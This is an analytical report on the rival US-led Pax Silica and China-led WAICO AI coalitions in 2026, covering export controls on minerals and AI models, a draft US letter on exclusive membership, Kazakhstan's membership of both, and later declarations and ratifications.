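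China has a good point that dividing into blocs would raise costs, since two sets of standards would mean duplicate work for companies and for countries that buy from both. American officials can answer that depending on one supplier is risky too, and China's own use of export controls is their best evidence.

### Critical minerals

China can be right about a principle even if its own conduct violates it. But that conduct matters to the countries China is addressing, because they need to know whether it would leave them free to choose if their choice hurt Chinese interests.

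China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry announced new export controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials. Some of the controls covered goods that foreign companies make outside China with controlled Chinese materials or technology, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). A Korean factory using those materials could have needed China's permission to sell to a German customer.

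A ministry spokesman said China imposed the controls because of the risk of diversion and an American rule of 29 September, which had extended US restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries. The law firm noted that the Chinese terms resembled American ones. China suspended the October measures for a year after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, but kept earlier licensing rules for several rare earths.

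China's Ministry of Commerce kept adding foreign companies to its control lists in 2026. In April it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to seven EU entities, including the arms maker FN Herstal. It also forbade organisations and individuals abroad to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to them, according to the ministry's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Adding Seven EU Entities to the Restricted Namelist* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said it listed ten American entities in June in response to a US list of "Chinese military companies". It added 14 more EU entities in July, the day after the EU put 14 Chinese companies on its own sanctions list, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026).

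Beijing generally defends its export controls as following international practice. Lin repeated this defence on 18 June when a reporter asked about a G7 statement on reducing dependence on single suppliers of minerals, as reported in *The Chinese side urges the G7 to stop undermining the international economic* (2026). In the same answer, he told the G7 to stop using "small clique" rules, according to Xinhua's *China urges G7 to abide by market economy principles* (2026).

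The defence works reasonably well for lists made in response to other lists, but badly when a company in an uninvolved third country has to ask China whom it may supply. The position paper says no country should "unilaterally impose rules on others", yet China's October 2025 controls did that. They also threatened countries with the loss of materials that are hard to replace, which is a heavier penalty than losing a seat in Pax Silica.

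### Chinese models abroad

In early July 2026, as China prepared to launch WAICO, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the talks covered both closed and more open models, but that any limits might apply only to future ones. The ministry did not comment. In April, Chinese planners had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

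China's government published a formal proposal on 16 October and took comments until 15 November. The proposal would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The outright bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The effect on most users abroad depends on how they get a model.

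| Way of getting the technology | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Websites, apps and APIs (links through which software uses a model on the company's servers) | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source releases | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
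| Other local deployment abroad of a restricted model | Counts as a technology export and needs a licence |

The ministry's main reason was safety. It cited AI that writes and alters malicious software, which attackers could use against power grids or government systems, and said that AI must remain under human control. It said the revision was routine and did not target any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The worry about malicious software is credible, and American officials gave similar reasons for restricting Anthropic's models in June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas,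 according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

So the proposal falls well short of a blockade, but it fits poorly with digital sovereignty in one respect. It leaves API access unrestricted, though a supplier can cut that access off. But a foreign government would need a licence to run a restricted model on its own servers, unless the developer has released the model openly. Chinese officials would then be deciding which technologies other countries can choose from. States normally control sensitive technology this way, but the United States does the same with chips.

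### Foreign AI services in China

Chinese users have little lawful access to American chatbots. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT's website. Since August 2023, its rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow the state's content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment. On the American side, OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from using its models.

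Some Chinese users get around both barriers through unofficial resellers. In 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, warned these users about security risks, and Chinese authorities also raised privacy concerns, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) likewise reports that China has restricted access to models such as Claude on security grounds.

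These limits are consistent with digital sovereignty as China defines it, because that definition gives the state the right to choose. They are harder to reconcile with Mao Ning's call for openness and a non-discriminatory environment, because Chinese companies that prefer American models and American companies that want to sell them have no say.

The same doctrine places duties on Chinese exporters. The Global AI Governance Initiative requires suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve, and opposes using AI to manipulate opinion there. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported in July that Chinese models continued to reflect political restrictions, and feared that these would influence AI systems elsewhere. Foreign developers can try to train the restrictions out of an open-weight model, but if they use an API, the Chinese supplier decides whether the restrictions stay.

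### Taiwan

China does insist on an exclusive choice on one issue, Taiwan. It refuses diplomatic relations with any government that recognises Taiwan, and it sometimes objects to lesser ties. When Lithuania allowed a "Taiwanese" representative office to open in 2021, its exports to China collapsed, and the EU took the matter to the World Trade Organization. China denied coercion. At the press conference where Lin spoke against technological blockades, he also praised Papua New Guinea for closing Taiwan's office there.

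Chinese officials see no contradiction, since they regard Taiwan as part of China and not as a possible partner for other states. Most governments have accepted the diplomatic rule. But under it, one power makes its friendship depend on whom else a country deals with, which is the kind of arrangement Lin objected to in August. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments can't plan their AI supply separately from the Taiwan question.

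### Whether WAICO is a bloc

If a bloc is any group of states with a dominant leader, WAICO and Pax Silica both qualify. Lin uses the word more narrowly, to mean a group that is also hostile to an outsider or presses states to choose sides. In August, WAICO seemed to fit that definition less than the draft letter did. Chinese officials said WAICO was compatible with other partnerships and offered training to developing countries whether or not they joined. They had also accepted a signature from a member of Pax Silica.

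The October proposal complicates this. According to Xinhua's Chinese report of 16 October, a commerce ministry spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. Membership would then bring easier access to technology that China restricts for others, though the ministry could still truthfully say that it was targeting no country.

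Preferences of this kind don't create a bloc on their own. Members of a free-trade area give one another lower tariffs, and most also trade with outsiders. China has not publicly required WAICO members to stay out of Pax Silica. But it could add such a requirement later, as American officials proposed to do with a coalition whose texts had not contained one, and governments that refused could lose their preferences.

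WAICO also fits uneasily with China's preference for the UN. In a white paper on global governance in June 2026, the Chinese government asked all countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". A month later it launched WAICO as a separate organisation for AI, though Chinese officials say WAICO will support the UN, as many specialised bodies do.

The comparison therefore supports China on the specific point Lin was addressing. A country could belong to both Pax Silica without the letter and WAICO as it stood in August, and it was American officials who wanted to change that. The comparison gives much less support to the broader claim that China leaves other countries free to choose. No WAICO member had yet made a choice that seriously damaged Chinese interests, such as helping the United States enforce chip controls, so nobody had seen how China would respond.

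## Kazakhstan, a member of both

In August 2026, Kazakhstan's government was the only one Reuters knew of that had already done what the draft letter would forbid. Kazakhstan, a landlocked country of about 20 million people between Russia and China, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement in July. It was not yet a member of WAICO because it had only signed the agreement.

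### Three signatures in three weeks

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, was in Washington on 25 June to sign the Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement. He hoped for investment and technology transfer in semiconductors, batteries and mineral processing, according to *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026) in the *Astana Times*, an English-language newspaper close to the Kazakh government. His ministry said the country would contribute critical minerals, energy, a location between Europe and Asia, and a growing IT sector, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*.

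On 16 July Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. This time he spoke more about influence, saying that countries now compete for talent, computing power and data, and for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules". The *Astana Times* quoted him in *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026), and added that Kazakhstan had offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia. The same minister signed all three texts, so the double membership was evidently deliberate.

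It is less clear whether he expected American officials to object. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, thinks he did not. Sánchez says in *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) that joining both was not a mistake in itself, but that the government miscalculated by not foreseeing a "red line". Azattyq Asia, which published the piece, is the Russian-language Central Asian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

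The date of the draft letter would help settle this. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* dates it to June, before the Shanghai ceremony. But Reuters could not date the letter, and Orda.kz may have confused it with the Statement, which the 35 governments signed that month.

### Tokayev's speech

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference on 17 July that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence" and argued that every state should have the chance to build its own digital infrastructure and institutions. Assel Bitabar describes the occasion in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Tokayev, a former diplomat in Beijing, opened in Mandarin. He spoke second, before two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General, and stood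 at Xi's right for the group photograph. Bitabar notes that hosts settle such details in advance, so they are a fair sign of how much China valued his presence.

Tokayev's principle does not favour China over the United States, since a ministry that runs only Chinese models is as much a consumer as one that rents only American chips. Kazakhstan still has to buy from somebody, and it gets more of its advanced AI technology from American companies than its prominence in Shanghai might suggest.

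### What Kazakhstan gets from each side

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its governments have wanted for decades to reduce that share. The government now hopes that AI will make the state and the economy run better and become an export industry. Tokayev set up a presidential council on AI in May 2025 and a ministry in September, and a law on AI took effect on 18 January 2026.

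Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use American chips, Nvidia H200s, and the first one started late because the country had to wait for a US export licence, RUSI reports. A much larger project, a group of data centres called Data Center Valley, is under construction at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The American developer Firebird is to help build it, and the plans include 100,000 Nvidia chips and an investment of $10 billion.

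On 2 October 2026, Firebird's local company and two Kazakh telecommunications companies signed an initial agreement for a data centre. Madiyev plans to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. At about two kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would power some 90,000 chips, so the minister's figures are roughly consistent. These figures are still plans, and the project needs chips that American officials can withhold.

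Kazakhstan's AI models draw on both American and Chinese technology. Developers built KazLLM and Sherkala, two leading Kazakh-language models, on open weights from the American company Meta. Another national model, AlemLLM, came out of a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, and Kazakh teachers have OpenAI licences, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article by Allen Alekeyev in the *Astana Times*. Google has agreed to run part of its cloud service from Astana, the capital. China also supplies parts of several layers of the AI stack and offers founding members of WAICO a place in discussions of standards and rules.

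The Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov says in The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) that the Americans are moving away from open source, while the Chinese initiative "envisages open source without restrictions". He concludes that Kazakhstan is probably closer to the Chinese approach.

This exaggerates on both counts. Two of Kazakhstan's own models depend on an American company's open weights, and Chinese officials were already discussing limits on overseas access to China's best models when he spoke. But he is right that a country without its own technology has reason to want access that does not depend on politics.

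### What the two powers want from Kazakhstan

The United States is mainly interested in Kazakhstan's mineral resources. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025, and it supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to operators of American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) gives these figures and notes that data centres need the electricity that reactors produce. Kazakhstan also has a plant that makes nuclear fuel pellets and products from beryllium, tantalum and niobium.

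Some of Kazakhstan's other attractions are still only plans. A Kazakh mining company plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in chips, and has a long-term supply agreement with Mitsubishi. That would be roughly 2% of world output, but nearly all the rest comes from China. A tungsten project with American support is also at the planning stage.

The United States was seeking these minerals before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica. In June an American envoy, Sergio Gor, took part in talks in Astana on critical minerals with all five Central Asian states. One reason for the interest, according to Azattyq Asia, is that China produced 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, nearly 70% of the world total, while the United States produced 51,000. When Jacob Helberg welcomed Kazakhstan to the coalition, he mentioned its minerals and its position on the Middle Corridor, a trade route from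 Central Asia across the Caspian Sea to Europe that avoids Russia.

China is one of Kazakhstan's main trading partners and buys its uranium. Xi announced the overland part of the Belt and Road Initiative in Astana in 2013, because the shortest rail routes from China to Europe cross Kazakhstan. Chinese officials say that joining WAICO does not affect a country's other partnerships, and their best evidence is Kazakhstan, a WAICO founder that also belongs to Pax Silica.

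These interests limit what expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica could achieve. American reactor operators would presumably keep buying Kazakh uranium. But an expulsion could weaken projects that rely on political support from Washington, such as the planned economic security zone, and it would leave mining investors less sure of American backing.

### Astana's response

Neither the Kazakh nor the American government had commented publicly on the Reuters report by 7 September, according to Azattyq Asia. Alekeyev wrote on 9 November that the Kazakh government had still not commented and that the letter remained unsent. Silence was probably sensible, since Kazakhstan did not have to answer a letter it had not received, and almost any public answer would have annoyed either the United States or China.

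American officials may have raised the matter privately. According to the news site Cronos.Asia, as relayed by Azattyq Asia, Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern that Kazakhstan was taking part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The account does not include the Kazakh reply. If the account is accurate, a senior American official told the government most affected the draft's position even though the letter had not been sent.

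Tokayev came closest to taking a public position in an interview with Xinhua around the end of August, before a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit. He said that AI should serve all humanity, that states should have fair access to modern technology, and that Kazakhstan's approach on these points was in harmony with China's. He also called WAICO a significant step towards an open system of international coordination.

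This is close to the first sentence of Lin Jian's 19 August answer, which described AI as an asset shared by all humanity. But Tokayev was speaking to a Chinese state agency, and in the quoted remarks he discusses access to technology. He does not criticise the United States or defend belonging to both groupings.

Kazakhstan also kept working with American partners. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Washington Model, a set of voluntary AI safety rules, at the White House. Three days later, on the day of the Firebird agreement, Tokayev made his own proposal, which built on those rules. On 6 November he and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI and security in Kazakhstan as part of the Aqaba Process, a series of talks that the king began in 2015 to coordinate counterterrorism.

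Alekeyev argues that Kazakhstan plays a different role with each side, offering Washington support for its norms and a platform to promote them, and offering Beijing an institutional presence. The division is less clear than that, since Madiyev said Kazakhstan joined WAICO to help write international rules. A fairer conclusion would be that Kazakhstan wants to take part in any body that writes such rules.

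### Whether a multi-vector policy can work for AI

Since soon after independence in 1991, Kazakhstan has followed what it calls a multi-vector foreign policy, keeping working ties with several great powers at once so that none can dictate to it. None of them has forced the others out. Kazakhstan belongs to a customs union with Russia, the American company Chevron is the largest shareholder in its biggest oil project, and a pipeline carries Kazakh oil to China.

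Those who think the policy can extend to AI point to Kazakhstan's bargaining power. *Kazakhstan's Multi-Vector Foreign Policy in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, argues that ties with both sides can be a source of leverage. Karazhanov expects American pressure to fail and thinks countries with agreements on critical minerals usually negotiate. Alekeyev makes a more theoretical case, using the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to set the framework in which other states and companies operate. The United States and China have such power over AI, but smaller states can still choose among the options that remain.

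A more practical argument is that risks vary by project. The Times of Central Asia observes that a link with WAICO matters more for data centres and advanced technology than for mines. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitment to share data, computing power or controlled technology, or to buy from particular suppliers.

Helberg drew a similar distinction at the Hudson Institute in January, when asked about countries such as Kazakhstan that have close relations with China. He separated minerals from chip manufacturing, said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and spoke of a "trust but verify" approach. On that view, American officials could buy Kazakh tungsten without worrying much about WAICO.

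But the distinction protects Kazakhstan's mineral exports better than its planned chip purchases. Its mines are in the less sensitive category, while the 100,000 advanced chips it wants for Ekibastuz are in the most sensitive one. Kazakhstan can use its uranium to bargain for the chips, but only up to a point, because it also needs the income from selling uranium.

The sceptics think that AI leaves less room for balancing than oil did. Freddy Jönsson, who chairs a Swedish defence foundation, wrote that for decades countries could trade with China, rely on American technology and stay somewhere in the middle politically, but that "this space is narrowing". A government that licenses chips has more reason than an oil buyer to care who else a country deals with, because chips work for years after delivery and other people can use them remotely.

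Kazakhstan's customs union with Russia adds to the worry about where goods end up. The Kazakh government has tightened its controls on dual-use goods and introduced an electronic system to track them. American officials can probably judge the safety of their chips better from that record than from Kazakhstan's signature in Shanghai.

Up to early November the policy was working, in that Kazakhstan had kept both memberships and signed new agreements with American companies. But Kazakhstan had not yet faced a formal demand, so this success proves little about what would happen if Washington sent the letter. Sánchez declines to guess what the Kazakh government will do, but says it may hold talks with Washington to ease tension and explain why it does not want to choose. He also warns that pressure could backfire, because on some questions he doubts that Kazakhstan would choose Washington over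 Beijing.

Kazakhstan also has options between defiance and withdrawal. It could put off ratifying the WAICO agreement, which would leave it a signatory but not a member. It could also seek observer status later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a summary from a project that represents European standards bodies in China, reports that WAICO's decision-making Council may admit any non-member state as an observer. The draft letter refers to "membership", which an observer would not hold. American officials might not accept the difference, but it would give both governments a way to avoid a public quarrel.

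### The three lists compared

SESEC also published the names of 37 WAICO signatories, which can be compared with the American lists. Several were missing from earlier press reports, including Cambodia, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman and Nicaragua. All five were among the first 29 signatories, so Reuters' regional figures for July were one short because they left out Nicaragua, and the 12 Asian countries included China.

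| Lists compared | Governments known to be on both | When they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration and AI Opportunity Statement | India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Qatar, the UAE and others | Declaration from December 2025, Statement in June 2026 |
| Pax Silica Declaration and WAICO agreement | Kazakhstan | 25 June and 16 July 2026 |
| AI Opportunity Statement and WAICO agreement | Kazakhstan | June and 16 July 2026 |

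The *Astana Times* was probably mistaken when it named Qatar and Egypt among the signatories in its July article, since neither appears in SESEC's list. If the article were correct, Qatar would be a second member of both, because it signed the Declaration in January.

On 22 October, RUSI still described Kazakhstan as the only signatory of the Declaration that also belonged to WAICO, and Alekeyev repeated on 9 November that no other country was known to be in both. An online list of Pax Silica's members later marked Singapore as a WAICO member too, but cited no source.

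It is less certain whether any of the governments that signed the Statement but not the Declaration had signed the WAICO agreement. Bahrain and Estonia had not. But Reuters, RUSI and the Kazakh press were looking for countries in both Pax Silica and WAICO, so their finding does not rule out that one of the others had signed in Shanghai. SESEC's list is also missing the 38th WAICO signatory that The Next Web counted in August.

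### Governments that joined only one grouping

Kazakhstan's neighbours Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan signed only the WAICO agreement, although they also took part in the June minerals talks with the United States. Other governments with strong ties to both the United States and China also joined only one grouping.

**The United Arab Emirates** signed the Declaration in January and the Statement in June. It has not joined WAICO, even though it belongs to BRICS, as China does. According to Dubai Eye's *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*, the state news agency WAM presented the June signature as a commitment to responsible AI. The Emirati delegation included representatives of G42, which needs American chips for its data centres.

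In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. The pressure came from worries about access to chips, long before anyone drafted a letter about membership. G42's proposed chip-tracking system goes further than phasing out Chinese hardware, and would rely on cryptographic tokens, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*. Kazakhstan could offer a similar system at Ekibastuz, which would address American worries about the chips more directly than leaving WAICO would.

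India also belongs to BRICS, and it too stayed out of WAICO. It signed the Declaration in February, during its own AI summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Indian government's Economic Survey described Pax Silica as a way to spread growth across the AI supply chain. India has a disputed border with China and had already banned many Chinese apps, so it had less to lose by staying out of a Chinese-led organisation than Kazakhstan would have had.

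**Indonesia**, by contrast, signed the WAICO agreement but had not joined Pax Silica. Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Since 1948, Indonesia's governments have described their foreign policy as "free and active", by which they mean staying out of alliances while working with everyone. That policy would allow Indonesia to join either group or both.

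In September, Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was considering its invitation to WAICO, which made it the most likely country to follow Kazakhstan in belonging to both. Expelling it would be harder to justify, because Singapore is a major centre for chip manufacturing and shipping, and the coalition would lose part of the supply chain it was meant to secure.

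## Both coalitions from September to December 2026

Allen Alekeyev wrote in the *Astana Times* on 9 November that the State Department had still not sent its draft letter, nearly three months after Reuters reported on it. It is unclear whether officials sent it later, rewrote it or dropped it. They had apparently not excluded any member either. In late October RUSI still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both groupings.

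The United States may still have been pursuing the policy. If Cronos.Asia's account of Paul Kapur's August visit to Astana is right, American officials were already making the letter's point in person. This helps them because it leaves no text that other governments can leak or criticize in detail.

In public, both powers spent the autumn building up their own coalitions. The United States gathered ten governments around a more detailed text, and China ratified the WAICO agreement.

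### The San Francisco Declaration

Jacob Helberg convened the ten governments at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an article by the Indian news agency ANI in the Times of Oman, describes the declaration's contents at length.

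The declaration is about supply chains for "Super Intelligence (SI)", where the earlier Pax Silica texts used "AI". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Today's AI already needs most of the chips, energy networks and ports in the declaration, so the new term changes the tone more than the scope.

The definitions matter more. In the founding Declaration, as published by the Government of Lithuania, the signatories wanted to protect "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure" but defined neither. The San Francisco text defines both broadly. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor who stole or acquired them a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage". Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications,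 energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption, hostile control and outsiders seeing the data that passes through this infrastructure.

Some signatories have Chinese companies in these places. Shanghai International Port Group opened a container terminal in Haifa, Israel, in 2021, and the Chinese shipping company COSCO opened one in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration does not name China. Israel and the UAE can therefore decide for themselves whether a Chinese-run terminal amounts to hostile control, at least until a partner disagrees.

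This approach suits the American security argument better than the draft letter's membership test did, because leaks and cut-offs happen at ports, data centres and factories, and the signatories have now agreed which of these to watch.

The signatories also recognised the importance of addressing "economic coercion", a subject missing from the founding Declaration. American and European officials often use the term for Chinese trade restrictions, such as those on rare earths, while Chinese officials use it for American pressure.

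The declaration apparently does not bar signatories from joining other groupings. Press accounts of the signing describe no such rule, which would have been the main news three months after the Reuters report. The declaration is political rather than legally binding. It creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and any concrete measures depend on later decisions.

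The signatories call themselves "aligned partners", which could still help American officials who want exclusive membership. "Aligned" is stronger than the "trusted partnership" of the AI Opportunity Statement, because a government that belongs to both groupings can be trustworthy but is harder to call aligned. However, India and the UAE signed as aligned partners while belonging to BRICS with China, so the term can't mean very much yet.

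The State Department said the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The path consists of five proposed working groups, most of which draw on earlier texts or projects.

| Proposed working group | Closest earlier commitment or project |
|---|---|
| Pro-innovation policy frameworks | The AI Opportunity Statement's priority on regulation |
| Adoption of "SI" in key economic sectors | The founding Declaration's aim of renewing "legacy industries" |
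| Supply chain cooperation across the technology stack | The main subject of the founding Declaration |
| Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs | Possibly Pax Pass and the planned economic security zones |
| Security and resilience | The founding Declaration's passage on protecting sensitive technologies |

Pax Silica had no standing bodies before, so working groups would be a real change if they meet regularly. They would also give members a place to argue about the rules, something European critics had said was missing. But Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments.

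### Why Kazakhstan was absent

Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco. The ten signatories were the first ten governments to sign the founding Declaration, from the seven of December 2025 to India in February 2026. None of the governments that joined from March onwards signed, and Kazakhstan joined in June. Its late joining is a simpler explanation for its absence than the draft letter's rule.

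Fourteen other countries and the EU were also missing, apparently for the same reason. None of the 14 is known to have signed the WAICO agreement. They include Panama, where the coalition's cargo project is to start, and the Philippines, which is to host an economic security zone. The United States is very unlikely to have meant to punish either country.

Objections from EU countries may also have contributed to the EU's absence. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days before the signing that these countries objected to vague definitions, the talk of superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Concern about that freedom had already slowed the EU's decision to join Pax Silica. The final definitions are broad, so the objection about vagueness seems to have had some basis.

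Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were nevertheless due to sign within days, according to *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The site labels the article as AI-generated from other sources' data, so it is a weak basis for a prediction, and it is unclear whether any of the four signed. If they did, the declaration was open to more than the first ten signatories. If all the other latecomers then signed and Kazakhstan alone did not, that would be fairly good evidence of a membership test.

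Singapore's signature is more informative than Kazakhstan's absence. In September Singapore was openly considering an invitation to join WAICO, and in November it was still one of the ten. It may have declined the invitation by then. If it had not, American officials were willing to include in the coalition's inner group a government that had not ruled out joining China's organisation.

The retreat shows how the United States could apply the letter's rule without sending the letter. It can invite only some members to the meetings where the work is done, while the others remain signatories.

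### American money by the first anniversary

Jeffrey Bean had wanted to see signed investments and appropriations by the coalition's first anniversary in December, but by mid-November the public record showed little of either. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated of the $250 million promised for the Pax Silica Fund, or how much the State Department had committed or spent.

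The cargo project was also hard to follow. The department opened the Silicon Highway competition on 12 August and closed it eight days later, which left applicants little time to design a customs system for several countries. It planned up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but told applicants that the project's $50 million would cover both the Panama pilot and any expansion elsewhere. The public listing gave total funding as $0, possibly for clerical reasons. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a winner by 17 November, but cautioned that an award might be missing from the records it searched.

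In its notes on the 2027 budget, a Senate committee called for a State Department strategy that covers the Pax Silica coalition, but these notes are not law.

The threat in the draft letter was about as weak in November as in August, because members still had few benefits to lose. The Silicon Highway could change this. Its software would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to identify risky shipments, and qualifying cargo would pass faster. Each country would keep the legal power to clear or stop goods. Few companies would notice if their government missed a summit, but a shipping company without trusted status would notice the delays immediately.

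### China's ratification of the WAICO agreement

The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, decided on 6 November to ratify the WAICO agreement. Asked about the decision three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that 38 countries had become founding members and that China, as initiator and host, had ratified first to show its sincerity and commitment, according to Xinhua. He said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and welcomed more countries to join.

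Guo did not say how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect, and public summaries of it do not give the number either. It was almost certainly not in force when he spoke, because he described the organisation as still being in preparation (筹建进程), and an agreement that took effect after one ratification would have bound only China.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a rough guide to how quickly WAICO could come into force. The bank's founders signed its articles of agreement in June 2015, and the articles took effect that December, after at least ten signatories with half of the capital had ratified them. WAICO would have to come into force by mid-January 2027 to match that pace. It might be slower, since the bank's members could expect loans and contracts.

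The number of founding members was still 38 in early November, unchanged since The Next Web reported it in mid-August. China's planning agency gave the same figure on 3 November, as reported in IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), and Guo repeated it six days later. Before mid-August, the number had risen from 29 to 38 in about a month.

Growth therefore seems to have stopped at about the time the draft letter became public. The letter may have discouraged some governments from joining, but the keenest countries tend to sign first, so growth might have slowed anyway. Membership may also have kept growing, because Guo counted only *founding* members. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gave that title to the countries at the July ceremony, and nine more had received it by August. If China then closed the list,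 a country that signed in October would be an ordinary member and would not appear in Guo's figure.

When Guo spoke, the other 37 countries, including Kazakhstan, had signed the agreement but, as far as is known, not yet ratified it.

### Chinese statements after 19 August

Chinese officials kept to Lin Jian's position but varied the emphasis with the occasion. The day after his answer, the foreign ministry and the UN opened a two-day conference on AI and human development in Xi'an. The ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, described AI as the product of humanity's collective wisdom, much as Lin had. He also warned against letting "individual countries and a small number of enterprises" monopolise AI resources (Sun, 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*). Lin had not mentioned companies. Sun also listed WAICO among the things China had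 already "established", more than two months before China ratified the agreement.

Lin himself was much sharper on 24 August. The *Global Times* asked him about an American official who had urged partners in the Americas to switch quickly from Chinese technology companies to suppliers the official considered reliable. Lin called the allegations "blatant tech-bullying and unilateral coercion" and told the United States to stop interfering with sovereign nations' right "to independently choose cooperation partners". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the exchange in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 24, 2026* (2026).

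Lin repeated the principle from five days earlier, but this time he named the United States. That supports the guess that his restraint on 19 August had to do with the letter being an unsent draft, since this time he was responding to an American official's public social media post. He also used the right to choose partners to defend Chinese suppliers, which ties the principle more closely to a commercial interest than his earlier answer did.

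Mao Ning replied to the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November. According to 金融界, she said that AI is the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. The relayed remarks do not mention taking sides or digital sovereignty, which is consistent with the declaration not having asked anyone to leave WAICO.

Her complaint differs from Lin's. In August China objected to a condition that would stop countries from having both partners, while in November it objected to ten governments working together without others. The ten had chosen each other, so the second objection is harder to reconcile with a right to choose one's partners.

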